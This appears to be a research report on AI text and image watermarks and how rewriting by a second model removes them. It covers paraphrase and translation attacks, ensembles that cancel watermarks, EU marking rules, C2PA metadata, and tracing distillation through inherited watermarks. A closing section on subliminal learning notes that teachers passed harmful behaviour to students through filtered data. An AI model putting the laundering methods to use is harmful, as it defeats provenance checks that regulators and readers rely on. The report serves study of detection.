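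The experiments behind the optimistic conclusion removed less of the watermark. When volunteers tried to remove it by hand, it could still be detected after about 800 tokens on average, even at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. The formula puts the green share at about 0.32 in that case, well above what a single machine rewrite left in *Chainwash*, although the two studies used different models and boosts. The volunteers may have reused more of the original phrases than a model does.

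Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested machine paraphrases by GPT-3.5 and Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing. Paraphrasing lowered the AUROC from above 0.999 to somewhat above 0.85 for texts of about 200 tokens, but it was above 0.9 at 600 tokens. GPT-3.5 often turned long passages into summaries, sometimes less than half as long, which left the detector with less text as well as a weaker signal. Copying watermarked text unchanged into a human document reduced detection far less than rewording did. The AUROC stayed above 0.95 when the researchers placed 150 watermarked tokens in a human document of 600 tokens.

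A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 can still miss many watermarked texts when false accusations must be kept rare. In *SemField*, Gumma, Majumdar and Poria (2026) retested twelve earlier watermarks. One had an AUROC of 0.96 after a full rewrite, but its detector missed half of the texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

Length therefore helps the newspaper little, because it has only one page of rental advice. GPT-3.5 is also an old model to use for rewriting. When Gumma and colleagues used a 2026 model from Alibaba's Qwen family, the green-list detector caught only 4% to 11% of the rewritten texts at a 1% false positive rate.

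### Lists that ignore the neighbouring words

If changes to neighbouring words spoil the score, a designer can stop the green list from depending on the exact words. The Unigram watermark uses one fixed green list for every position. SIR uses a trained model to produce similar lists for passages with similar meanings, so a reworded context should lead to much the same list.

In *Revisiting the Robustness of Watermarking to Paraphrasing Attacks*, Rastogi and Pruthi (2024) tested two watermarks, Unigram and SIR, on 200-token texts at a 1% false positive rate. A light paraphrase reduced detection from 99% to 89% for Unigram and from 93% to 46% for SIR. A heavier paraphrase reduced it to 63% for Unigram and 24% for SIR. Unigram, which favors a fixed list of tokens, was thus more robust to ordinary rewording.

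A watermark that always favors the same list of words is vulnerable because those words become slightly too common in everything the model writes. SIR was designed to avoid this problem by varying its lists, but on unfamiliar kinds of text the lists were much alike. Rastogi and Pruthi estimated the lists from samples of output, and detection fell below 10% for both watermarks once a paraphraser could use the estimates. A third scheme, Adaptive Text Watermark, lost only about 10% of its detection rate under the same attack.

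Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2025) found in *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* that rewriters tuned against watermarks evaded every scheme they surveyed. The tenant's rewriter has no such tuning and no estimate of any watermark's list. The results for ordinary paraphrases are the ones that apply to everyday laundering.

### Putting the mark in the meaning of sentences

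SemStamp, from 2024, watermarks text by selecting whole sentences. According to *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026), the software converts each candidate sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. These numbers are the sentence's coordinates in a space that the watermark divides into regions. The software accepts the sentence if it lands in an allowed region and otherwise has the model write another. A paraphrase should land close to the original sentence, so it may stay in the same region. SemStamp's successor, k-SemStamp, draws the regions around natural clusters of meaning so that fewer sentences lie near a border.

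In a retest of k-SemStamp for the same paper, 2.1% of sentence positions still had no fitting candidate after a hundred attempts, so the software used the last candidate anyway.

SemStamp also shares a problem with the green list, because the allowed regions for each sentence depend on the sentence before it. A rewriter that reorders the sentences in a paragraph disrupts this sequence. According to *SAMark* (May 2026), *PMark* (2025) doesn't depend on context but still ties its requirements to the position of each sentence. The SAMark watermark avoids this by using the same allowed region for the whole response.

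SemField, from October 2026, has no regions at all. The key defines a secret direction, ω, in the space of meanings. The software adds up the vectors of all the sentences in a document to get a total, A, and scores the document by how strongly that total points in the secret direction:

Z = (ω · A) / |A|

For each new sentence, the model writes 64 candidates, and the software picks the one that raises Z the most. In text unrelated to the key, Z behaves like an ordinary z-score, averaging 0. Z is computed from a sum, so shuffling the sentences doesn't change it. In a two-sided version, the first sentence determines whether the document should lean towards the direction or away from it.

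On one of the three source models, a full rewrite lowered the average Z from 4.4 to 3.1, or about 70% of the original score. The average text in *Chainwash* kept 26% after one rewrite. The 3.1 average was still only slightly above the threshold for a 1% false positive rate, which was about 2.6, and many rewritten texts fell just below that threshold.

The table gives the share of texts that detectors still caught after a full rewording, at a 1% false positive rate. The ranges cover two source models and two collections of text for *SAMark*, and two of the three source models for *SemField*. Before the rewording, the same detectors caught between 86% and 100% of the texts.

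| Watermark | What carries the mark | Tests in *SAMark* | Tests by Gumma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | Words | 27–46% | 4–11% |
| SynthID-Text | Words | 10–25% | 8–11% |
| SemStamp | Sentences | 17–40% | 9–13% |
| PMark | Sentences | 28–58% | 14–23% |
| SAMark | Sentences | 73–90% | 60–67% |
| SemField, two-sided | Sentences | – | 69–76% |

The early sentence-based watermarks did not survive rewriting much better than the word-based ones, so embedding the watermark in the meaning of sentences was not enough by itself. The larger gains came with designs that also do not depend on sentence order.

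The detection rates in the table also fall from one paper to the next. *PMark* reports more than 75% detection after GPT-3.5 paraphrased whole paragraphs, but in later tests its rate fell to 28–58% and then to 14–23%. SAMark's rate fell from 73–90% in its own paper to 60–67% in the tests by Gumma and colleagues. This may be partly because the rewriters improved and the later tests used smaller source models, but developers also tend to know their own method best and tune it accordingly. SemField's figures come from its own developers, so it seems sensible to expect somewhat lower rates until someone else has tested it.

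Detection rates also depend on how researchers set the threshold. Gumma and colleagues repeated their tests with thresholds fixed in advance on 10,000 unmarked documents, as a real service would have to do. SAMark's detection rate after rewriting then dropped to between 44% and 47%, while the two-sided SemField's was 69% to 78% across all three models. The detector for another watermark, SimMark, reacted to unrelated sentences that the researchers added to dilute the text, and not to a watermark. Heavy dilution produced an apparent detection rate of nearly 100%, but it also raised the average score of unmarked documents from 0.22 to 12.39.

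Translating a text into another language and back removed less of the watermark than paraphrasing it. In the *SAMark* tests, the green-list detector still caught 54% to 67% of the texts after this double translation, presumably because many of the original words return.

Summarizing, another common kind of rewriting, drops sentences as well as rewording them. Gumma and colleagues tested the effect of dropping sentences alone. When they deleted 80% of the sentences and left the rest unchanged, detection was still 79% to 84% for the two-sided SemField but fell to between 21% and 23% for SAMark. A real summary would lower detection further for both, since it also rewords the sentences it keeps.

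### What meaning-based marks cost

These methods generate dozens of candidate sentences for each one they keep. According to *SAMark*, SemStamp and k-SemStamp sample about 65 tokens for each token in the finished text, PMark about 50 and SAMark about 47. The green list and SynthID-Text sample only one. In the tested setup, SAMark took 0.22 seconds per token and the green list 0.04. For a company that answers millions of requests a day, the extra computation may matter more than any difference in robustness.

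SemField needs many candidates per sentence to be reliably detected. Its average detection rate over clean and paraphrased texts was 4% with two candidates, 90% with 64 and 95% with 128. More random sampling also helped, raising detection after a full rewrite from 66% to 92% on one model. But perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to another model, rose fivefold, and Gumma and colleagues warn that such sentences can be unnatural and awkward.

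A sentence-level watermark also needs candidate sentences that differ in meaning. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) notes that methods such as SemStamp perform poorly on translations even without paraphrasing, because all acceptable translations of a sentence mean nearly the same thing. The tenant's question has a similar problem, because only one notice period is correct. Gumma and colleagues leave for future work a sentence-selection method that accounts for correctness.

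SemField could distinguish different owners' watermarks. In a test with 100 keys, the right key detected the watermark in 99.5% of documents, while a wrong key detected one in about 1.1%, close to the intended false positive rate. The test used unedited text from a small model, but the result suggests that several companies could use the same method without often mistaking each other's output for their own.

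### When several watermarked models write together

Separate keys have a drawback if somebody combines several models. *Linear Ensembles Wash Away Watermarks* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studies text in which each word is chosen using the averaged probabilities of several models. Each company's watermark pushes the probabilities in its own random direction, so the pushes tend to cancel, much as independent measurement errors do. Wu and colleagues prove that the average approaches what the models would have produced without watermarks. The random part of the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N models, but another part, which depends on the strength of the watermarks, doesn't shrink.

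The experiments covered six watermarks and three language models. Individually, the watermarked models had z-scores between 5 and 304. With three models combined, every score was below the detection threshold of 4, and with five the highest was 2.2. According to the abstract, three models are enough to get below 2, but this holds for most combinations, not all. Detectors that read only the finished text still flagged between 11% and 43% of the five-model texts at a 5% false positive rate, so some of the watermark signal remained.

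This differs from laundering because there is no finished original for a second model to rewrite. It also requires access to the models' probabilities, which ordinary chat products don't provide. In a control experiment where the models coordinated their watermarks, the watermarks' effects added up, and the z-scores of all the schemes stayed above 4. Wu and colleagues conclude that companies would need to coordinate. However, a signal common to all of them would not by itself show which company's model wrote a text.

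### Pictures that a second model redraws

In 2023, Zhao and others published a proof that generative AI can remove invisible watermarks from images by regenerating them. They studied models that a researcher could run and control, while Yang and colleagues tested commercial editors that anyone can use.

The researchers took 100 photographs, many with rich textures, large flat areas or visible writing, and marked each one separately with three watermarks. DwtDct and DwtDctSvd hide bits in the frequency components of a picture, and RivaGAN uses a trained neural network to hide and read them. They used only marked pictures whose hidden bits were readable before editing. Each of the six editors then redrew each marked picture once, producing 1,800 outputs. The table gives the bit error rates, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The last column gives PSNR, a pixel-by-pixel measure of similarity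 to the marked picture, where higher values mean a closer copy.

| Editor | DwtDct | DwtDctSvd | RivaGAN | Similarity (PSNR, dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 14.0 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 15.1 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 17.0 |
| Nano Banana | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 20.5 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 25.9 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 30.3 |

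Newer image editors kept more of the watermark. From the first to the latest model, the average error rate fell from 0.48 to 0.41 for OpenAI's GPT Image and from 0.33 to 0.27 for Google's Nano Banana. This is probably because the newer models copy their input more closely, including fine detail that carries part of the hidden signal. A more capable model therefore does not always remove more of the watermark. With text, a more capable model has more ways to say the same thing, but users of an image editor usually want everything they didn't mention to stay the same.

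A watermark can still be detectable when its payload is unreadable. If a RivaGAN payload has 32 bits, an error rate of 0.12 after Nano Banana 2 redraws the picture would leave about 28 of them correct. Random guessing does that well only about once in 100,000 tries, so an owner who knows the payload could still recognise it. After GPT Image 2 redraws the picture, about 20 bits would be correct, and guessing does at least that well about one time in nine.

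DwtDct is the exception to the trend, with an error rate of about 0.41 for all three Google editors. Even a very faithful copy can lose its watermark, as Yang and colleagues argue from this result, but DwtDct was fragile to begin with. A conventional noise filter produced the same error rate and stayed closer to the clean picture than Nano Banana 2 did. RivaGAN is a more informative test because the same filter caused an error rate of only 0.02, compared with 0.36 for GPT Image 2.

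GPT Image 2 removed watermarks most effectively and also changed the images most visibly. It kept the scene but altered exposure, texture, edges and areas that looked like writing. Its pictures often scored higher than the originals on automatic quality measures because it brightened dark photographs and sharpened blurred ones.

The wording of the request barely affected the watermark. For DwtDct, the error rate differed by less than 0.01 between a minimal request to recreate the picture and a long, detailed one.

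Yang and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and they tested only watermarks that software adds to a finished image. Their results don't cover methods such as Tree-Ring and Stable Signature, which build the mark into the generation process, or SynthID, Google's watermark for images.

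## What do marking rules and products expect of the model that rewrites?

European Union law requires companies to mark what their models generate, including most of what those models rewrite, but it does not require them to keep another company's watermark. If the company that provides the tenant's second model follows the rules, the friendlier version of the rental advice should carry that company's mark instead of Claude's.

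### Who has to mark a rewrite

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-made. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as that is technically feasible. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

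The duty also covers AI systems that alter existing content. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2026), it applies whether a person or a machine produced the original. The company behind the second model must therefore mark the tenant's new version, even though Claude wrote the first draft.

The marking rules exempt standard editing and changes that don't substantially alter the input. The Commission's examples of exempt work include grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and AI translation. Summaries and paraphrasing that changes "style, structure and meaning" beyond minor corrections need a mark. Laundering keeps the meaning, so a company could argue that a faithful paraphrase doesn't fit that description. The argument looks weak, because elsewhere in the guidelines a material change to the style alone goes beyond standard editing.

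Translation leaves a larger gap. The Next Web (2026) observes that grammar fixes legally need no mark and contain too few new words to hold one. A translation has enough new words to hold a mark, but the translating model's provider has no duty to add one, even though translation removes the first watermark. If the tenant asks for the advice in Polish, the text can end up with no mark without anyone breaking the law. Anthropic marks Claude's translations anyway.

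The guidelines also leave out source code, a model's chain of thought and messages that only other machines read. Article 50(2) therefore does little for agent monitoring, which depends largely on this material.

### The code of practice

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) turned the article into a list of measures. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign get a simpler way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's web page on the code. Anthropic counts about 190 signatories, and Information Age lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among them.

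For pictures, sound, video and text inside files such as PDFs, Measure 1.1 normally requires both signed metadata and a watermark. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer, can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Signatories must apply it to texts longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Bontcheva and colleagues consider current watermarks too unreliable below that length. A model that condenses a page of Claude's advice into a hundred words probably destroys Claude's watermark, and it doesn't have to add its own because the summary is too short.

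Signatories may also keep a log of their outputs, but a log alone does not satisfy the code. Bontcheva and colleagues define logging as recording and indexing content verbatim, which allows a quick check of whether a text is already known. The tenant's friendlier version would not match such an entry word for word.

Measure 1.2 comes closest to a duty towards other companies' marks. When a signatory's system transforms a file, the signatory must make its best efforts to retain existing metadata. It must also forbid users to remove metadata deliberately, although developers of open-source systems only have to mention this as good practice in their documentation. The duty to preserve marks does not extend to watermarks, which is probably unavoidable for text. A company can't recognise another company's watermark without the key, and the only sure way to preserve one is to leave the words unchanged,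 which is incompatible with a request to rewrite them.

Signatories also promise not to offer tools whose purpose is to circumvent machine-readable marks. This would cover a product sold as a watermark remover, but not a general chatbot that removes a watermark in the course of rewriting text in a friendlier tone for a user.

Under Measure 3.3, the first company's marks should survive typical processing as far as is technically feasible. The listed examples include paraphrasing and translation cycles (into another language and back), along with cropping and file compression. One-way translation isn't listed, though the list is open-ended.

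For text, companies will have to rely heavily on the qualifier "technically feasible". Detectors for SynthID-Text missed most texts after a full rewording. The Commission's guidelines let companies take costs into account and don't require them to adopt methods that are still experimental. The sentence-level watermarks that survive rewriting best are new and expensive to run, so a regulator would struggle to insist on them at present.

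The measure sets no minimum detection rate either. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test their marks against benchmarks of their own. This is a rather weak check, since researchers who retest a watermark have tended to find lower detection rates than its developers did.

### Claude's watermark in practice

Anthropic signed the code in July 2026 and uses a version of SynthID-Text. All 19 models on Anthropic's current list support the watermark, including several released before August. For six of the older ones, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes certain sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours the most likely words.

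The watermark works at the level of the model, so it also appears when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. An app that rewrites text with Claude therefore marks its output even if the developer doesn't know about the watermark. Anthropic applies the mark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region.

Access to the detector is much narrower. It is in private preview for regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups, along with some businesses that have to check their own Claude output. The newspaper in the rental example could apply, but the tenant's landlord could do so only if they belonged to one of those groups. The code permits this restriction for free-form text because a text detector can give misleading or low-confidence results. But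 anyone can use a free tool to check files for Claude's signed metadata.

Anthropic acknowledges that paraphrase and translation can remove the text watermark. Anthropic's suggestion that a fully reworded text may no longer count as AI-generated is hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines, at least when an AI does the rewording. Article 50(2) covers content that an AI system generated or altered beyond standard editing, so the second model's rewrite is enough to bring the tenant's version within it.

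In August 2026, developers released tools they said could remove Claude's watermark. Outsiders can't easily verify this, because a proper test requires running Anthropic's detector before and after removal. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, nevertheless treats deliberate removal as something one person, Meyer, has shown. Without published detector results, that seems like too little evidence to establish that the tools work, and ordinary rewriting is the better-documented problem.

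### OpenAI and Google

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in the EU, and let developers who use its models through the API choose to switch the watermark on (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). OpenAI's tests showed that editing can weaken the mark. The company calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations" in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. It is giving researchers access to the detector first.

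Because of these choices, a tenant in Lyon who asks ChatGPT to reword Claude's advice should get OpenAI's watermark in place of Claude's. In London, the reworded text may have no watermark, because the UK is outside the EU. It is also uncertain whether text from a rewriting app built on OpenAI's API would be marked. If the app serves customers in the EU, its maker is responsible for marking the output and would have to opt in to OpenAI's watermark or find another method.

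Google already watermarks most of the text its AI generates, according to Information Age. In October, Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presents the detector as a way to identify content from Google's AI and industry partners' tools. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a checker for images, video and audio, so it would not help with a paragraph of rental advice.

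Public checking of text therefore lags behind marking. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, began the family of watermarks that Claude uses with a proposal in 2022. *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reported on the day the transition period ended that he was pleased the law had passed but disappointed by the lack of effective detectors for the public.

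### What signed metadata can record

Signed metadata can include a record of a file's earlier versions. Under C2PA, the note attached to a file is called a *manifest*. It has three main parts:

1. Assertions are individual statements about the file, such as which program made it, when, and whether a generative model was involved. One of them normally contains a hash of the file's content.
2. The claim lists the assertions and ties them together.
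3. The signature, made with the company's private key, lets anyone check who signed the claim and whether somebody has altered it since.

If someone changes a pixel and leaves the old manifest in place, the hash no longer matches and the checking software reports a problem. The signature proves that the signer made the assertions about this particular file, not that the assertions are true or complete.

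C2PA calls the files that went into a new one its *ingredients*. Suppose a designer generates a street scene with Gemini, uploads the original file to ChatGPT and asks for a watercolour version. The new picture needs its own manifest because its pixels are different. That manifest can list the Gemini picture as an ingredient and include its old manifest, so a journalist who opens the watercolour could see both companies' signatures. This is the most direct way to preserve the first model's name when a picture is redrawn, and it works even if the redrawing completely erased the first watermark.

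The record depends on both the designer and the second company. If the designer uploads a screenshot, the editor receives a new file without a manifest, so it has no ingredient history to pass on. Format conversion and re-saving can also strip the metadata, and a file that has lost its manifest looks like one that never had one. The second company could also omit the history. Measure 1.2 calls for best efforts to retain existing metadata but allows signatories to replace it where necessary to keep the information accurate. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers don't have to keep a full provenance chain. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage signatories to record the names of the AI system and its provider but don't require it.

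Text usually loses this protection the first time someone copies and pastes it. If a company's model writes rental advice as a PDF, the file can carry a manifest. But when a tenant copies a paragraph into another company's chatbot, the manifest stays in the PDF, so the second company receives no metadata to retain.

### One company's mark replaces another's

The mark that remains in pasted text depends largely on the last model to rewrite it thoroughly. The table shows what a later check could find after a model fully rewrites several hundred words written by Claude, assuming each company's watermark works as announced.

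| Last rewriter | Watermark to expect |
|---|---|
| Claude again | Claude's, in the new wording |
| ChatGPT, for a user in the EU | OpenAI's |
| ChatGPT, for a user elsewhere | Possibly none |
| An app built on OpenAI's API | OpenAI's, if the developer opted in |
| Gemini | Google's, in most cases |
| An open-weight model on the tenant's laptop | None, unless the software adds one |
| A person | None |

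If every rewriter marked its output, a text could pass through ten models and still show that a machine wrote it, but not which machine produced the first draft. Yang and colleagues describe this kind of provenance substitution for pictures.

The swap does little harm to the main purpose of Article 50(2), which the Commission describes as helping people tell AI content from other content. A reader can learn from either company's mark that a machine wrote the rental advice.

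A watermark can mislead readers about which company's model made a mistake. If Claude gave the tenant the wrong notice period and Gemini repeated the error in friendlier words, a check would find Google's watermark and no sign of Claude. The watermark would correctly show that Google's model chose the words, but a newspaper would be wrong to blame Google for introducing the error. Unless it has other evidence, a newspaper would do well to write only that a model "processed" the text.

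Even establishing the simpler fact that a machine wrote the text requires finding the right detector. The newspaper doesn't know which models the tenant used or how many, so at present it would have to try one company's detector after another. Measure 3.4 gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They can route queries to each other's detectors through a common interface, build a shared detector, add a publicly readable "signpost" to the content that indicates which detector to use, or choose another method that works comparably well.

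Trying every detector increases the chance of a false positive. If 20 detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, and their errors are independent, at least one of them will flag about 18% of human texts. To bring the combined rate back to 1%, each detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.05%. At that stricter threshold, the detectors would miss more of the texts that have lost part of their watermark to editing. A signpost would avoid most of this problem by sending each text to a single detector. Rewriting may remove the signpost from free-form text, but a rewriter that adds its own would still direct the newspaper to the most recent mark.

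Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can also remove the evidence of machine origin. Article 50(2) applies to a complete AI system even under an open-source licence, but not to a bare model released for others to build on. The Commission encourages developers of such models to build in marking but can't require it under this article. Whoever runs a downloaded model also controls the software that chooses each word, which is where a watermark like Claude's is added.

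The rewriter doesn't have to be a powerful model either, since the small open models in *Chainwash* removed most of the watermark. If a text passes through five commercial models that mark their output and then through one of these small models, the last step can erase all the earlier marks. The code includes an optional fallback called forensic detection, which looks for typical features of AI output instead of a deliberate mark. Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider it mature enough to meet the law's requirements.

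## Can training data be traced after a model has rewritten it?

Rewriting usually removes most of the traces that connect a model to its training data, but some of what the model learned from that data can remain in its behaviour. When Anthropic accused Chinese rivals in 2026 of training on Claude's answers, it relied mainly on account and traffic records, which are unaffected by rewriting the answers.

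A novelist who wants to know whether a model learned from her books has the exact text and can test the model with it. An AI company may want to find out whether a rival trained a model on its chatbot's answers. It usually doesn't know which of its millions of answers the rival kept, but it can watermark all of them before sending them out.

### Tests for a person's documents

*Membership inference* tests whether a model's training data included a particular document. In its simplest form it has three steps:

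1. The investigator runs the document through the model and records the probability that the model gives each token, based on the tokens before it.
2. The investigator averages these into one figure, the loss, which is low when the text holds few surprises for the model.
3. The investigator compares the loss with the value expected for similar text that the model has never seen.

For a document of T tokens, the loss is

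L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A very low loss on a document suggests that the model has memorised it, but this is weak evidence without a good comparison, because any model trained on a few rental contracts can easily predict the next one. Measuring loss also requires the model's probabilities, which ordinary chat products don't show.

*Dataset inference* pools the weak evidence from many documents. The novelist needs two collections, one of published chapters that the developer may have used and one of similar chapters that she never released. She then tests whether the published ones have a lower average loss. If each collection has n documents and the averages differ by d standard deviations, the z-score is about

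z = d × √(n/2)

If d is 0.1, a random training document has a lower loss than a random unseen one only 53% of the time, which is too close to chance to judge a single chapter. But with 3,200 documents in each collection, z reaches 4. The collections must also match in every way except whether the model trained on them. If the published chapters are ten years older than the drafts, the model may predict them better because their style is more familiar.

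If the developer has a second model reword the chapters before training, the trained model is not trained on the novelist's own sentences, so its loss on them should fall less. If d drops from 0.1 to 0.05, the novelist needs 12,800 documents in each collection instead of 3,200, and few authors have written that much. A loose rewrite could reduce d much further, although character names and unusual phrases might keep it above zero.

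Owners can instead mark their data with invented facts. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) add passages about a made-up entity and its attributes to the data. If a model later gives those attributes in answer to ordinary questions, it probably learned them from the marked data. Models learned the invented facts better when the passages were longer and more numerous and covered more varied attributes. A faithful rewrite would have to keep these facts, so the mark should survive rewording better than a pattern of word choices. A summary could still drop them, however, and the method requires owners to publish false statements, which a newspaper can hardly do.

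### Watermarks that a student inherits

In distillation, a *student* model trains on answers written by a *teacher* model. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a student can inherit its teacher's watermark, which they call *radioactivity*. A green-list watermark makes the teacher more likely to produce certain tokens after certain other tokens, and a student that learns to imitate the teacher's text picks up a weaker form of the same bias. The teacher's owner can then test for the watermark by running the usual detector on the student's replies to unrelated prompts.

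This test suits a company that doesn't know which answers a rival took, because it doesn't require the original training text. With access to the student's weights, Sander and colleagues detected radioactivity with a p-value below 0.00001 when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. But models that have learned a watermark can lose it after further training on normal text, according to *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023).

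Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, tested whether a teacher model's watermark can still be detected in its students' output when the training data is paraphrased first. A nine-billion-parameter teacher wrote 200,000 question-and-answer pairs with either a green-list watermark or SynthID-Text. The researchers trained two smaller students on the original pairs in one version of the experiment and on pairs reworded by an ordinary paraphrasing model in another. They then had the students write text from unrelated prompts and checked it for the teacher's watermark.

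The table gives median p-values for the larger student, Llama-7b. The first column includes the number of preceding tokens that set the watermark's seed.

| Watermark | Student text tested, in tokens | Trained on original answers | Trained on paraphrased answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, 0 preceding tokens | 3,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁸¹ | 0.00001 |
| Green list, 1 | 30,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 0.0000001 |
| Green list, 2 | 1,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.86 |
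| SynthID-Text, 0 | 3,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.81 |
| SynthID-Text, 1 | 30,000 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.015 |
| SynthID-Text, 2 | 1,000,000 | 0.58 | about 1 |

The p-values in the first two rows rise enormously but are still low enough to clearly indicate a watermark. Converted to z-scores, they imply that paraphrasing removed 72% to 78% of the inherited signal. In *Chainwash*, a single rewrite removed 74% of the excess green tokens from the text itself. The two studies used different models and settings, so the match may be partly luck, but it makes sense that a student model would inherit roughly as much of the watermark as the rewrite leaves in the text.

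An investigator can also collect far more text from a student model than the newspaper has of the tenant's advice. For SynthID-Text with one preceding token, 30,000 tokens gave a p-value of 0.015 after paraphrasing. If the signal kept growing at the same rate, about 100,000 tokens would bring the z-score to 4. Anyone can get that much text from a public chatbot.

Testing more text doesn't help if the student never learned the pattern. When the watermark depended on the two preceding tokens, SynthID-Text left no detectable trace in the student, even without paraphrasing. When it depended on three, neither watermark left a detectable trace in samples of a million tokens. Pan and colleagues explain that students learn a watermark's preference only for tokens that follow sequences common in the training data, and longer sequences are rarer. Since longer windows also keep a watermark more secret,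 a company that wants secrecy may have to give up radioactivity.

The paraphrasing also hurt the student's performance. The next table shows Llama-7b's scores, averaged across the six watermark settings. ARC Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MT-Bench grades open-ended answers out of ten.

| Test | Before distillation | Trained on original answers | Trained on paraphrased answers |
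|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 41.8% | 45.1% | 42.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 34.1% | 41.5% | 40.1% |
| MT-Bench | 2.64 | 4.10 | 3.16 |

After paraphrasing, the student kept about four fifths of its gain on TruthfulQA but only a third on MT-Bench and a quarter on ARC Challenge. By that measure the laundering worked rather poorly, since it removed much of the useful content along with the watermark. The paraphraser dates from 2023, though, and a current model would probably lose less of that content. Pan and colleagues also tested a method designed to counter inherited watermarks. In most settings it left no convincing trace of the watermark, and the student's scores were within 5% of those from direct training, or higher.

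Inherited watermarks can interfere with each other even if nobody tries to remove them. When half of the student's data came from a teacher with a green-list watermark and half from one with SynthID-Text, the green-list p-value rose from 4 × 10⁻²⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁹, and the SynthID-Text p-value rose from 7 × 10⁻¹¹ to 0.003. Detection weakened partly because each teacher supplied half as much data. Adding more teachers, each with its own key, made detection even harder, while the student's performance stayed about the same. A laboratory that collects answers from several companies' chatbots may therefore unintentionally weaken the evidence against itself.

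### Rephrasing as a way to add a mark

Data owners can also use rewriting to make their text traceable. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, a Meta study, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) had a model rephrase existing documents while adding a watermark. An encyclopedia could publish the rephrased articles and later test a suspect model for radioactivity. The watermark could also reveal that a chatbot looks up the articles when it answers questions, even if it was not trained on them.

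An owner rephrasing a document to watermark it can take hours, whereas a chatbot has to reply within seconds. Fernandez and colleagues tried several ways of using that extra time, including larger rephrasing models and multiple candidate versions of the text. They also used a second model to help the detector focus on places where the wording could have varied. These methods produced marks that were easy to detect in Wikipedia articles and books, and they preserved the meaning well. Code was harder to mark because a reworded program still has to run correctly.

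The novelist is unlikely to let a model reword her books, so the method seems better suited to manuals and reference works. It can't protect copies already online, which have no watermark. A developer could also weaken the watermark by rephrasing the marked articles again before training, much as the paraphraser did in the study by Pan and colleagues.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

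A student can also inherit things that its teacher's owner never meant to mark. In 2025, Cloud and others described *subliminal learning*, in which a student picks up a trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the usual experiment:

1. Researchers give the teacher a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
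2. The teacher answers questions that have nothing to do with cats.
3. The researchers train the student on those answers.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

In one of the original experiments, a teacher model that favoured owls wrote only sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any that referred to the trait. Student models trained on the rest chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Other teacher models passed on broadly harmful behaviour through numbers, even after the researchers filtered out those with negative associations.

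The effect appears most reliably when teacher and student start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes an explanation. Telling a model to love cats has much the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to its internal activations. Training on the teacher's answers gives the student a similar vector. A vector that represents cats in one model may have no particular meaning in another, which would explain why the trait often fails to pass between different models.

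The signal also seems to be concentrated in a few tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that earlier researchers traced most of the transfer to rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens, and that masking those tokens during training removed most of the effect. The trait therefore looks much like a watermark, and one would expect a rewriter that chooses its own words to remove it.

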